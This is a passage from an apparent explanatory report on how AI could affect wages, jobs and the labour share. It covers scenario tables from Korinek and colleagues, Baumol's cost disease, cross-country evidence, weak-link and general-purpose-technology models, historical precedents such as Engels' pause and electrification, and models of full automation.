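AI affects only cognitive occupations, which the paper defines as management, professional, sales and office jobs. They employ 62% of American workers. All other workers, from electricians to care assistants, are in the second group. In the results below, percentages with a plus or minus sign are differences from an economy without AI, except those for employment, which are changes from mid-2026.

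| Results for 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Return on capital after depreciation | 6.5% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Capital stock | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Average wage | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
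| Total pay of all workers | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total income from capital | – | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Cognitive employment | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The average wage in the extreme scenario overstates workers' gains because it covers only people with jobs. Total pay rises by just 0.5%, so pay per person in the labour force is about the same as it would be without AI. Nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore the cognitive workers' income and leave everyone else more than 20% better off.

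They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do and ran the answers through the model. The median result was a 2.6% rise in the average wage, close to the substantial scenario. That scenario therefore matches common opinion, but this isn't evidence that it is likely.

The next table varies only the supply of capital.

| κ | Average wage, substantial | Average wage, extreme | Return on capital, extreme |
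|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6% | −9.2% | 10.3% |
| 3 | +2.1% | +9.7% | 8.3% |
| 6 | +3.7% | +18.3% | 7.5% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | +30.1% | 6.5% |

In the extreme scenario, changing κ from 1 to unlimited moves the average wage by almost 40 percentage points, even though the AI systems are the same. We can therefore infer little about the average wage from progress in AI unless we also know how quickly firms can build the equipment and what investors charge to finance it.

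Scarce capital can also make it expensive to compensate those who lose. In one example, Korinek and colleagues used the capabilities from the substantial scenario, set κ to 1, and assumed that AI does 90% of the affected work alone and creates no new tasks. Output is then 7.2% higher than without AI, but total pay is lower by 4.3% of GDP, or about 7% of what workers would have earned. Compensating cognitive workers for their losses would take 84% of the economy's gain.

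### Why pay diverges between the two groups

Workers outside cognitive occupations gain because the economy needs their work in fairly fixed proportion to everything else. If AI speeds up building designs and permits, for example, developers start more projects and need more builders. In the model,

growth in demand for other workers ≈ growth in output − σ × growth in their pay

In the extreme scenario, output rises by about a third, but other occupations gain only about 14% more workers because cognitive workers find it hard to move into them. Employers in those occupations compete for workers, and pay there rises by a third. The size of this raise depends on how hard it is to change occupation, and Korinek and colleagues have no direct evidence for the values they chose for this difficulty. If displaced cognitive workers could retrain quickly, pay would rise less in the other occupations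 and fall less in their own.

In the substantial scenario, a study like Apollo's would find that pay in cognitive occupations had fallen by about 6% relative to other occupations, even though cognitive workers' pay would be only 0.3% lower than without AI. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, says that knowledge workers' wages "don't rise" in this scenario. That is true only relative to an economy without AI, in which real pay grows by about 1.7% a year. Cognitive workers' real pay would still be more than 5% higher in 2030 than in 2026, whereas in the extreme scenario it would be about 6% lower.

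How much of the loss falls on pay rather than jobs depends on how quickly pay adjusts. In the main results, cognitive workers' pay moves halfway in a year towards the level at which all of them would find work. The table shows the extreme scenario with other speeds of adjustment. Its last row is the average wage multiplied by the number of people employed.

| Part of the pay gap left after a year | None | 50% | 75% | 90% |
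|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in cognitive occupations | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
| Pay in other occupations | +70.1% | +33.6% | +25.8% | +21.1% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| Average wage | +1.6% | +9.7% | +11.1% | +11.9% |
| Total pay of all workers | +2.3% | +0.5% | −0.6% | −1.4% |

When pay is more rigid, the average wage is higher but total pay is lower. Rigid pay protects those who keep their jobs, and those who lose them no longer count towards the average. The average wage alone is therefore misleading, since it is highest in the last column, where almost a quarter of cognitive workers are unemployed. The evidence on rigidity is mixed, since employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff but quickly adjust what they offer new recruits.

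### What the model leaves out

Some omissions make the results too favourable to workers. The model leaves out advances in robotics, which could automate the manual work that pays much better in the extreme scenario. It also assumes that an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, whereas research that the paper cites finds that displaced workers typically earn 10% to 20% less in their next job. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, points out that the model calculates output without accounting for whether anyone can afford to buy it. Unemployed people spend less, which could put others out of work.

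Other omissions have the opposite effect. In the paper's model, machines don't get better at the tasks they already did before 2024, although such improvements raise wages without displacing anyone. Research also speeds up very little in the model, and more than one economist who reviewed the paper thought it underestimates how much AI could accelerate technological progress.

Some reviewers questioned whether exposed occupations will shrink at all. The model can't be used to test this, because it sets σ at 0.5, and at that value demand can't rise enough in response to lower prices for cognitive employment to grow.

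The rapid growth in the extreme scenario could also reduce the supply of capital, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now. Output grows by 15.4% in the year to 2030, a rate that Ben Moll and Alex Imas consider implausible within the next decade, according to Nolan. In the version of *Uneven Growth* that includes growth, each extra percentage point of lasting growth raises the return that savers require by two points. Korinek and colleagues leave this link out but acknowledge that it could raise the return on capital substantially. Rapid growth that people expected to be brief would have a smaller effect, but even a modest one would matter, because the return in the extreme scenario is 8.3% and the whole rise in the average wage would disappear at a little over 9%.

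## How spending and jobs move to other industries

When a service becomes cheap and buyers don't want any more of it, they spend the savings elsewhere, and other industries may hire some of the workers automation has displaced. How much this helps workers depends on how much of this spending goes to wages and on who can do the new jobs.

### Where the saved money goes

Suppose a household pays $100 a year for its tax return. Tax preparers, who earn $30 an hour, get $60 of this, and the other $40 covers offices, equipment and profit. AI then halves the price. The household still files one return a year, so it spends the $50 it saves on other things.

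The table compares spending the $50 on home help, where workers receive 80% of each dollar, with spending it on housing, where they receive 20%. It also compares two ways AI could produce the saving. AI could halve every cost of preparing a return, including office space, or it could replace only labour, so the whole $50 comes out of the preparers' pay.

| What AI saves | Where the $50 goes | Pay in tax preparation | Pay in the other industry | Total pay |
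|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | $60 | – | $60 |
| Half of every cost | Home help | $30 | $40 | $70 |
| Half of every cost | Housing | $30 | $10 | $40 |
| Labour only | Home help | $10 | $40 | $50 |
| Labour only | Housing | $10 | $10 | $20 |

If AI cuts all costs in the same proportion, total pay rises when the money saved goes to an industry that spends more of each dollar on labour than tax preparation did, and falls when it goes to one that spends less. If AI replaces only labour, total pay falls in both cases at the old hourly rates, because all of the $50 saved came out of pay, and even a home-help agency has to spend some of it on cars and offices.

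Jobs can increase even when total pay falls. In the fourth row, tax preparers lose an hour and 40 minutes of work. If home helpers earn $20 an hour, the $40 pays for two hours of their work. Total hours therefore rise from 2 to about 2.3, while average pay falls from $30 to about $21 an hour. A tax preparer who becomes a home helper takes a pay cut of a third, and saving $50 a year on a tax return makes up for little of it.

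### Baumol's cost disease

Workers already in the receiving industries can earn more without becoming more productive. In 1967 the economist William Baumol explained why the cost of services such as teaching and nursing keeps rising when their productivity hardly grows. These services compete for workers with industries whose productivity does grow.

Suppose factory workers and nurses both earn $20 an hour, and a factory worker makes ten lamps an hour that sell for $2 each. Productivity in the factory then doubles, the price of a lamp stays at $2, and competition between factories for workers raises their pay to $40. A hospital that still offers $20 loses nurses and attracts no trainees, so it has to offer close to $40 too. An hour of nursing then costs as much as about twenty lamps, up from ten.

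Economists call this rise in service costs Baumol's cost disease, although the extra money the hospital spends goes to the nurse as higher pay. A nurse whose pay has doubled can buy twice as many lamps, but no more haircuts or childcare, because those prices have also doubled. If the nurse spends half on goods and half on services, the new pay buys about 41% more overall.

The example depends on factory owners wanting to hire at $40. If machines had replaced the factory workers instead, the owners would have no reason to raise pay, and the workers they laid off might apply to hospitals. Nurses could still gain, because cheaper goods leave people with more money to spend on health care, but they would face more competition for jobs.

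How much nurses gain depends on how easily other people can become nurses. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) treats nurses, teachers and similar workers as a group that AI can't replace and that no one else can join. In the model, this group receives a fixed share of all spending, so its pay grows as fast as GDP. If people can move freely into nursing, nurses' pay rises only as fast as everyone else's, which may be much slower than GDP growth.

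### The cost of public services

Someone has to pay for the nurse's raise, and in Europe it is mostly the taxpayer. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, study the effect on government budgets with a model of the European Union. It has a market sector and a public-service sector, and workers can move freely between them. In either sector, the cost of a unit of output is

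P = c^I × W^(1 − I)

where I is the share of tasks that machines do, c is the cost of doing a task by machine, and W is the wage. A pay rise therefore adds more to costs in the sector where people do more of the work, which is public services.

In the main scenario, machines take over another 5% of all tasks in the market sector and another 2.5% in public services, and each newly automated task initially costs 20% less. If people previously did 60% of tasks in the market sector and 80% in public services, the formula implies that pay rises by about 2% and public services become about 1% more expensive relative to market goods. Output grows by 12%, so nurses gain far less than in Jackson and Kanik's model. Most of the extra income goes to the owners of the additional machines.

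If governments expand these services to meet household demand, the budget deficit rises by nearly 1% of output. Higher relative costs account for less than a tenth of a percentage point of this, because pay rises so little. Nearly all of the increase comes from weaker tax revenue. Governments in most EU countries tax labour more heavily than capital, so when income shifts towards capital, revenue grows more slowly than the economy. For example, if the tax rate on labour is 20 percentage points higher than the rate on capital, a four-point fall in the labour share reduces revenue by 0.8% of output.

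A richer economy can still afford better public services. In the main scenario, governments can expand them by 7.3% without a larger deficit, but households would want 11.3% more. If governments don't expand them at all, the deficit falls by 1.5% of output. These results assume that investors supply any amount of capital at a constant price. With a fixed capital stock, the deficit still rises, but by less, and wages fall, so nurses' pay doesn't rise.

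### Employment and the labour share in 19 countries

Much of the evidence on whether other industries make up for lost jobs comes from *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?* (Autor and Salomons, 2018). They followed 28 industries in 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007, excluding farming and public administration, and measured technological progress by growth in total factor productivity. To predict what would happen to an industry in one country, they used the productivity growth of the same industry in the other countries. This prevents a local boom, or an error in one country's data, from being mistaken for an effect of technology.

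They then added up the effects through four channels. First, when an industry becomes more productive, its own employment and labour share can change. Second, employment and the labour share can change among its customers, who may buy its product more cheaply, and its suppliers, who may get more or fewer orders. Third, higher productivity raises total income, which people spend on the output of all industries (final demand). Fourth, spending shifts between industries, which changes the national labour share if the growing industries spend a larger or smaller share of their income on labour than the shrinking ones.

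| Channel | Effect on employment, per year | Effect on the labour share, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Own industry | −0.22% | −0.14% |
| Productivity growth at suppliers | +0.35% | −0.01% |
| Productivity growth at customers | +0.05% | −0.06% |
| Final demand | +0.30% | −0.02% |
| Shifts between industries | – | −0.05% |
| Total | +0.48% | −0.27% |

Over 37 years, these effects together raise employment by almost a fifth and lower the labour share from 67% by roughly six percentage points, or about 10%.

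Within an industry, 1% more productivity was associated with about 0.4% to 0.8% fewer workers relative to other industries. Under Bessen's basic rule, this implies an ε of roughly 0.2 to 0.6, although the rule uses output per hour rather than total factor productivity. Customers still responded to the lower prices. Autor and Salomons's earlier *Does Productivity Growth Threaten Employment?* (2017) found that consumption of an industry's output rose with its productivity even as its employment fell. The gains for other industries were largest when productivity grew in shops, hotels and similar services.

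The 2018 data also support Baumol's theory. When an industry's productivity rose, its total wage bill and hours of work fell by about the same proportion, so its hourly pay barely changed relative to other industries. We would expect this if employers in different industries compete for the same workers.

Employment and the labour share moved in opposite directions because growth in other industries can replace lost jobs but doesn't usually raise those industries' labour shares. Suppose two industries each earn $100 and pay $60 of it to workers. One automates and now pays only $50. The other grows by 20%, employs 20% more people and now pays its workers $72. Total pay rises from $120 to $122, so if hourly pay is unchanged, total hours worked rise slightly. But total income rises from $200 to $220, so the labour share falls from 60% to 55%. To restore it, the second industry would have to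 spend a larger part of its income on labour, and higher sales alone don't lead it to do that.

Shifts in spending can raise the labour share when people spend more on labour-intensive services. Some people did, and the shrinking of manufacturing, mining and utilities on its own raised the labour share slightly. Real estate had the opposite effect. It employs few people relative to its income, its productivity didn't grow, and its share of spending rose. On its own it lowered the labour share by 0.09% a year, more than the net effect of all shifts between industries. The housing row of the tax-return example shows the same effect on a smaller scale.

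Total factor productivity covers every kind of improvement, so the estimates don't isolate automation. The link between productivity and a falling labour share was absent in the 1970s and appeared in the 1980s, which fits a shift towards technology that replaces workers. But it doesn't explain why the labour share fell even faster in the 2000s.

Two economists who commented on the paper raised further doubts. John Haltiwanger pointed out that 45% of the American industries in the data had falling productivity over the whole period. Hardly anyone believes their technology got worse, so productivity is probably a poor measure of innovation. Richard Rogerson objected that the results are correlations, and that total employment in the long run also depends on how much people want to work. In a standard model, richer people may choose to work no more than before, however productive they become.

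Rogerson's objection is most serious for the final-demand estimate. That estimate compares growth in output and employment across whole countries over time, without the controls that Autor and Salomons used for the other channels. A growing population raises both output and employment, so its effect could be mistaken for an effect of productivity. Without the final-demand channel, the total effect on employment is still positive, at about 0.18% a year. The evidence that other industries made up for the direct job losses is therefore stronger than the evidence for a large net gain.

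### Weak links

Redirected spending helps workers most when the automated product is useless without something that people still provide. Suppose a hospital spends equal amounts on diagnosis and nursing, and AI halves the cost of a diagnosis. Patients need both, so the hospital can't replace nurses with extra diagnoses. The ratio of diagnosis spending to nursing spending is proportional to the price of diagnosis relative to nursing, raised to the power 1 − σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. With a σ of 0.5, nursing's share of spending rises from 50% to 59%. If diagnoses could easily replace nursing, with a σ of 2, nursing's share would fall to 33%.

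Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same reasoning to every task in the economy. They call the tasks that machines do badly "weak links", because total output can't exceed what the scarcest task allows. If machines perform tasks that make up a share s of GDP in unlimited quantity, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, an unlimited supply of software would raise output by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at about a third of GDP. An unlimited supply of it would raise output by less than a fifth with their preferred σ of 0.3, but would more than triple output with a σ of 0.75.

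The small gain in output comes with a large shift in income. Once cognitive work is unlimited, nobody pays for it, so all of GDP goes to the remaining tasks, instead of two-thirds. With a σ of 0.3, income from these tasks rises by nearly 80%. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably do for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia who is confused at night. Electricians and carers would earn much more, unless millions of former office workers moved into those jobs. Owners of land and machines would also receive part of the gain.

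Studies of how firms substitute between capital and labour support a low σ. Most find an elasticity below 1, with estimates from 0.3 to 0.7. In the model, σ should be lower than these estimates, because firms can also respond to a change in prices by using machines for more tasks.

The other evidence is what firms spend on computing. The share of American business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace everything else firms use, their share would have grown as they got cheaper. But the rise in the 1990s shows that the share can grow for a time as prices fall, if firms find enough new uses for computers. The figures date from 2024 or earlier, before much of the recent spending on AI data centres.

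These estimates describe how firms respond to ordinary changes in the prices of machines and labour, so they may be a poor guide to what happens when cognitive work is almost free. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a contribution to an online debate about remote work, similarly argues that today's elasticity for the economy as a whole can't show whether a bottleneck exists. The overall σ could be high even if nothing can replace one particular task, or low because of habits that firms would change if the savings were large enough. For example, a builder who can't find electricians might switch to factory-made houses that need less wiring on site.

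Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks and underestimates how general AI will be. The blogger expects automation to reach the remaining tasks sooner, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

For workers, when the weak links are automated matters more than the value of σ, because weak links raise pay only as long as people have to do them. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, better machines alone would shrink capital's share of income towards zero, but automating more tasks outweighs this effect in the long run.

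### Do displaced workers gain from the new jobs?

*Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor*, published in August 2026 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that if self-driving taxis lower fares, passengers will spend the savings on other things and other employers will hire. In its account, displaced drivers look for jobs that use related skills, and output rises because the economy gets the same rides plus whatever they now produce. ITIF adds that many of the jobs machines could take, such as packing and telemarketing, leave people tired and dissatisfied. It recommends retraining workers rather than slowing automation.

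ITIF criticises a report by three MIT economists, who want AI that makes workers' skills more valuable. In one of their examples, a robot learns to install cable. Demand for cable may soar as the price falls, but electricians' skills lose value because the robot does the work. ITIF replies that society should judge a technology by its total effect rather than its effect on one occupation. Autor and Salomons' results support ITIF's view on total employment, but they support the MIT economists on the labour share, where other industries did not make up the loss.

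ITIF also cites official data on Americans who lost a job they had held for at least three years. About 66% were working again when surveyed, including 74.5% of those aged 25 to 54. Most of those in new full-time jobs earned at least as much as before. These figures show that most displaced workers find work again, but they are weaker evidence that those workers do well. A third had no job when surveyed, and the comparison of earnings leaves out people who found only part-time work. If five in six of the re-employed work full-time, for instance, and 60% of those earn at least as much as before, then only a third of all displaced workers have full-time jobs that match their old pay. ITIF doesn't say whether the comparison allows for inflation, and the survey covers layoffs of every kind, many of them unrelated to automation.

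In Jackson and Kanik's model, workers can lose even if all of them find new jobs. Those whom AI can replace have to compete with it on price, so their pay falls as AI gets cheaper. They move to tasks that AI doesn't do, but they earn less than before even though GDP is higher. Markets don't compensate them automatically, but because total output grows, taxes on the winners could do so in full. The tax needed to maintain their old standard of living rises at first, then falls as the economy becomes so rich that a small share of its income is enough.

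Pay in the new jobs depends on whether displaced workers can qualify for them. Suppose redirected spending raises demand for both home helpers and nurses by 4%. Former office workers can become home helpers within weeks, and their arrival raises the number of people willing to do that work at the old wage by 6%. With both elasticities in the earlier pay formula set to 1, employment of home helpers rises by 5% and their pay falls by 1%. Nursing requires years of training, so no displaced workers join at first. With a θ of 0.5, nurses' pay rises by about 2.7% and their number by 1.3%.

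The jobs that displaced workers can get most easily are often those where their arrival holds down pay, including for existing workers. Health care, which accounts for much of recent American hiring, offers both easily learned jobs and ones that take years of training. Over a decade, more people can train as nurses, which gives more of them access to better-paid work but also slows the pay growth that made nursing attractive.

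## General-purpose technologies: many industries automating at once

Tax preparers displaced by AI can become home helpers or nurses because AI has left those jobs largely untouched. A technology that reaches most industries at once leaves fewer jobs for displaced workers to move to, although it may also create more kinds of new work.

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in the 1990s for a technology that most industries use, that keeps improving for a long time, and that makes research more productive in the industries that use it. Electricity, for example, led to the washing machine, the radio and the computer. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey add that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes. This excludes the felt-tip pen, which people use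 everywhere but could easily replace.

### More new work, but fewer places to go

The third feature is good for wages if the new products need people to make, sell or repair them. In the task model, this work counts as new tasks. But an invention that AI makes possible may need hardly any human work from the start. In *AI as the next GPT*, Trajtenberg therefore distinguishes innovations that enhance human abilities from those that replace people, and expects the second kind to leave mostly poor jobs.

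The first feature works against displaced workers. Suppose automating industries employ a share m of the workforce and cut a fraction d of their jobs. To take in everyone who leaves, the other industries must grow by

d × m / (1 − m)

The table sets d at 20%.

| Share of workers in automating industries | Share of all workers displaced | Job growth needed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 2.2% |
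| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 90% | 18% | 180% |

From the first row to the last, the number of displaced workers rises ninefold, but the percentage by which other jobs must grow to employ them rises 81-fold. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030, other occupations would have to grow by 35% to employ all the displaced cognitive workers, but they grow by only about 14%.

### Why pay may stall before it rises

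A new general-purpose technology is of little use until people have invented the parts and equipment it needs. Electric motors needed power lines and machines designed for them, and parts made for steam engines didn't fit. Helpman and Trajtenberg model this delay in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*. In the first phase, firms keep producing with the old technology while some workers move from production to research, so output stalls or falls. In the second phase, firms switch to the new technology, and output and real wages rise.

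The real wage in the model is proportional to

q × n^b

where q is the quality of the technology in use, n is the number of complementary inputs available for it, and b measures how much additional inputs help. In the first phase, nobody develops more inputs for the old technology, so n is fixed and pay is flat. Suppose the old technology has 100 inputs, the new one is twice as good, b is 0.5, and researchers complete five new inputs a year.

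| Years since the new technology arrived | Inputs for it | Wage it could support | Actual wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 63 | 100 |
| 5 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 50 | 141 | 141 |
| 20 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

The first phase lasts five years in this example. If the new technology were only 1.5 times as good, it would need 44 inputs to match the old one, which would take nearly nine years. The first phase also lasts longer when the old technology has more inputs of its own or when research is slower. Research needs skilled workers, so they gain first, while unskilled workers' pay stagnates until the second phase.

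A larger population can supply more researchers, which shortens the first phase in this model. Petsas (2003), in *The dynamic effects of general purpose technologies on Schumpeterian growth*, argues that research also becomes harder in a larger economy, and in his version the cycle keeps its length. He assumes that adoption follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again:

share of industries using the technology = 1 / (1 + e^−(γ + δt))

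Here t is time in years, γ sets the starting point and δ sets the speed. Going from 10% of industries to 90% takes about 44 years if δ is 0.1, but only about nine if it is 0.5. Faster adoption brings the gains sooner, but more industries shed workers at the same time.

Bekar and his co-authors object that the early models produce a slump because their designers wanted to explain one. The models allow only one general-purpose technology at a time, for example, and assume that everyone knows from the start how valuable it will become. Later models drop these assumptions, and in many of them growth can pick up without slowing first. A general-purpose technology can therefore cause wages to stall, but it doesn't have to.

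### Steam power and Engels' pause

According to Wladawsky-Berger (2019), James Watt's improved steam engine of the late eighteenth century had no perceptible effect on the British economy until the 1830s because productivity grew in only a few industries. British workers waited even longer for higher pay. Robert Allen (2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by 12%. He named this period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s. By the wage identity, these figures imply that the labour share fell by 23%, for example from 60% to 46%, if the same price index applies to output and wages.

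Allen argues that a shortage of capital (a low κ in the earlier wage equation) held pay down for decades. New machinery raised the demand for capital, but most saving came from property owners, who could not supply enough at the old rate of return. The profit rate doubled between 1800 and 1840. Owners reinvested their profits, and once the capital stock had caught up, pay rose faster than output. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew by 123% and output per worker by 90%.

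In Helpman and Trajtenberg's first phase, output stalls along with wages, but in Britain output per worker was already growing and the gains went to owners. The period is therefore better evidence for the effect of scarce capital than for the two-phase model. War with France, rapid population growth and tariffs on imported grain may also have held real wages down.

The size of the pause depends on the wage series. Allen used Charles Feinstein's, who found that the living standards of working-class families improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark's series, based on building workers' wages and a different price index, shows larger gains. Allen replied that better price data bring Clark's results closer to Feinstein's. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf pointed out that daily wages don't show how many days people worked. Using annual contracts, they concluded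 that earlier estimates had understated both the length of the working year in the industrial period and, as a result, workers' yearly incomes. But a longer working year raises income without raising hourly pay. The pause is a plausible precedent for AI, though its depth is still in dispute.

### Electrification

Electricity fits the two-phase model better. According to *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), economic growth was slower after the arrival of both electricity and information technology than in the decades just before each. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but total factor productivity in American manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s, when it grew by more than 5% a year. At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine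 its own motor and rearranged the factory.

*Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* (Gaggl, Gray and colleagues, 2021) compares American counties between 1910 and 1940, because national trends can't separate the effect of electricity from everything else that happened in those decades. Prosperous counties may have attracted power lines, so the comparison relies on how suitable local rivers were for hydroelectric power. The average expansion of the grid raised the share of workers operating machines by 3.3 percentage points and reduced the share of farmers by 2.1 points. So electricity moved people into factories, but a change in shares doesn't show whether total employment or pay rose.

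Taryn Dinkelman's *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment* (2011) examines both pay and employment in rural South Africa in the 1990s. Flat land is cheaper to connect to the grid, so she used the slope of the land to predict which communities got electricity. Women's employment rose by about nine percentage points within five years. Women's wages appear to have fallen, while men's earnings rose. She argues that electric cooking and lighting freed women from housework, so more of them looked for paid work. In the earlier formula for pay and jobs, this is a rise in S, the number of people able and willing to do a job. The result concerns electricity in homes rather than factories, and flat land may also have made roads and other services cheaper, which would have affected jobs too.

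### How well AI fits the definition

There is stronger evidence that AI could be used for a broad range of work than that people already use it that way. For *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023), people and a language model rated the tasks of American occupations. About 80% of workers were in occupations where language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks, and 19% were in occupations where they could affect at least half. But the Anthropic Institute estimates that people were using AI for only about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026.

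Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, reports that the computing power used to train leading AI models grows more than fourfold a year, while better algorithms make each unit of it 2.5 times as effective each year. Together, these increase effective computing power tenfold annually. Part of this growth depends on rising investment, which can't outgrow the economy forever.

The ratings by Eloundou and colleagues also show that much of the potential time saving depends on complementary inventions. A language model alone could make about 15% of tasks much faster without loss of quality, and with software built around it, the share rises to about half. Firms also have to retrain staff and reorganise work, which costs money before it brings in any. Chen and Stratton's finding that AI agents raised the amount of code but not of finished software is consistent with such an investment phase, but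 also with the agents being less useful than they looked.

AI could shorten the first phase by doing some of the complementary research itself. That would raise wages sooner but give displaced workers less time to retrain.

Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* describes a study by Manning and Aguirre, which found that workers in occupations highly exposed to AI tended to be better able to adapt to displacement. About 7.2 million American workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, were highly exposed and had a low capacity to adapt. But being able to adapt helps less when many others have to change jobs at the same time. An accountant with savings and transferable skills can easily become a financial analyst if only accounting is automated, but not if AI also does the analyst's work.

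### When machines can do every task

In the limiting case, every industry can be automated. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies an economy with artificial general intelligence, where computing power (compute) can do all useful work at a finite cost. Restrepo also assumes that compute grows without limit.

He divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which does not. Machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. If only people did a bottleneck task, a growing economy would run short of it, and its price would rise until it was worth using compute to do it. This would happen even with the tasks machines do least well, where the theory of comparative advantage suggests people could specialise.

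A worker is then worth the compute that their work saves. If v is the output from one extra unit of compute, k is the number of units needed to replace a worker, L is the number of workers and Q is the total amount of compute, then

wage = v × k

labour share = kL / (Q + kL)

The second formula assumes that all work is bottleneck work. For supplementary work that only people do, v × k is an upper limit on the wage, because at a higher wage it would pay to automate the work. In the table, 100 workers each do the work of ten units of compute, and each unit produces $5,000 a year.

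| Units of compute | Total output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% |
| 99,000 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% |

*Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2021) surveys a wide range of growth models, including some in which capital can replace labour completely. In the simplest of these, machines add to output without making workers more productive. The wage therefore stays constant as capital accumulates, even if output grows fifty-fold, and the labour share again tends to zero.

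Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they would in an economy without compute. If they earned less, some of them could leave, work as people did before compute, and produce more than the rest of the economy lost when they left. In an efficient market, they would already have done so. The proof covers total wages, so some groups can still lose, and it assumes that people and compute are the only scarce inputs.

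Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that today's economy is a different starting point because it is already partly automated. Existing machines make people's remaining tasks more valuable, and workers lose that advantage when machines can do those tasks too. Wages collapse at full automation in Korinek and Suh's model for the same reason, so their result is compatible with Restrepo's.

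How suddenly pay changes depends partly on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and algorithms are the obstacle, firms automate each task as soon as an algorithm can do it. Workers whose skills are still irreplaceable may earn a large premium, which disappears as soon as machines can do all of their tasks.

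Thompson and his colleagues expect a slow transition. They cite a study of computer vision in which employing people for many tasks would remain cheaper than automation for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also cite the best AI score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, which was 16% in 2025. Later models have scored far higher, but a machine that can do a job may still cost more than a person.

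### Assumptions that make wages rise, level off or fall

| Assumption | Average wage in the long run | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| People and compute are the only scarce inputs | Levels off | Tends to zero |
| AI also advances technology | Keeps rising | Tends to zero |
| Land or energy is scarce too | Can fall | Tends to zero |
| Buyers want people for some services | Rises with output | Stays above zero |
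| Some tasks are always too complex for machines | Can keep rising | Depends on the pace of automation |

Research changes the result because better technology makes both compute and people more productive. If compute grows by 10% a year and technology improves by only 5% a year as ideas get harder to find, Restrepo's formulas imply that wages grow by 5% a year and output by 15%. Workers' share of output shrinks, but their pay doubles every 14 years. Korinek and Suh likewise find that automated research can benefit workers even after wages have collapsed, though they expect fixed resources to limit growth eventually.

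Scarce land lowers wages, because data centres and people compete for it. If land receives 10% of income and machines raise the total amount of work done tenfold, each worker has a tenth as much land to work with, and the wage falls by about 21%. A thousandfold increase halves the wage. Landowners gain more than workers lose, so a worker who also owns land may gain overall. Energy has a similar effect if its supply is fixed, but Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both land and energy.

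People may also want some services only from other people. Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child. Thompson and his co-authors reply that compute couldn't replace athletes, because human effort is the point of sport. Korinek's examples of such services include religious practice and personal connection. If machines can't replace people in this work at any price, the upper limit on wages disappears, and Baumol's cost disease raises pay as the economy grows.

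After full automation, how much pay rises depends on the share of income that buyers spend on services from people. Suppose workers receive 60% of income today and would then earn only the 5% spent on those services. Output would have to grow twelvefold just to restore the average wage. If output grew tenfold, the average wage would be 17% lower than today. If buyers spent 20% of their income on such services, the same growth would more than triple the average wage.

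## Unemployment: job search, slow wages and lost spending

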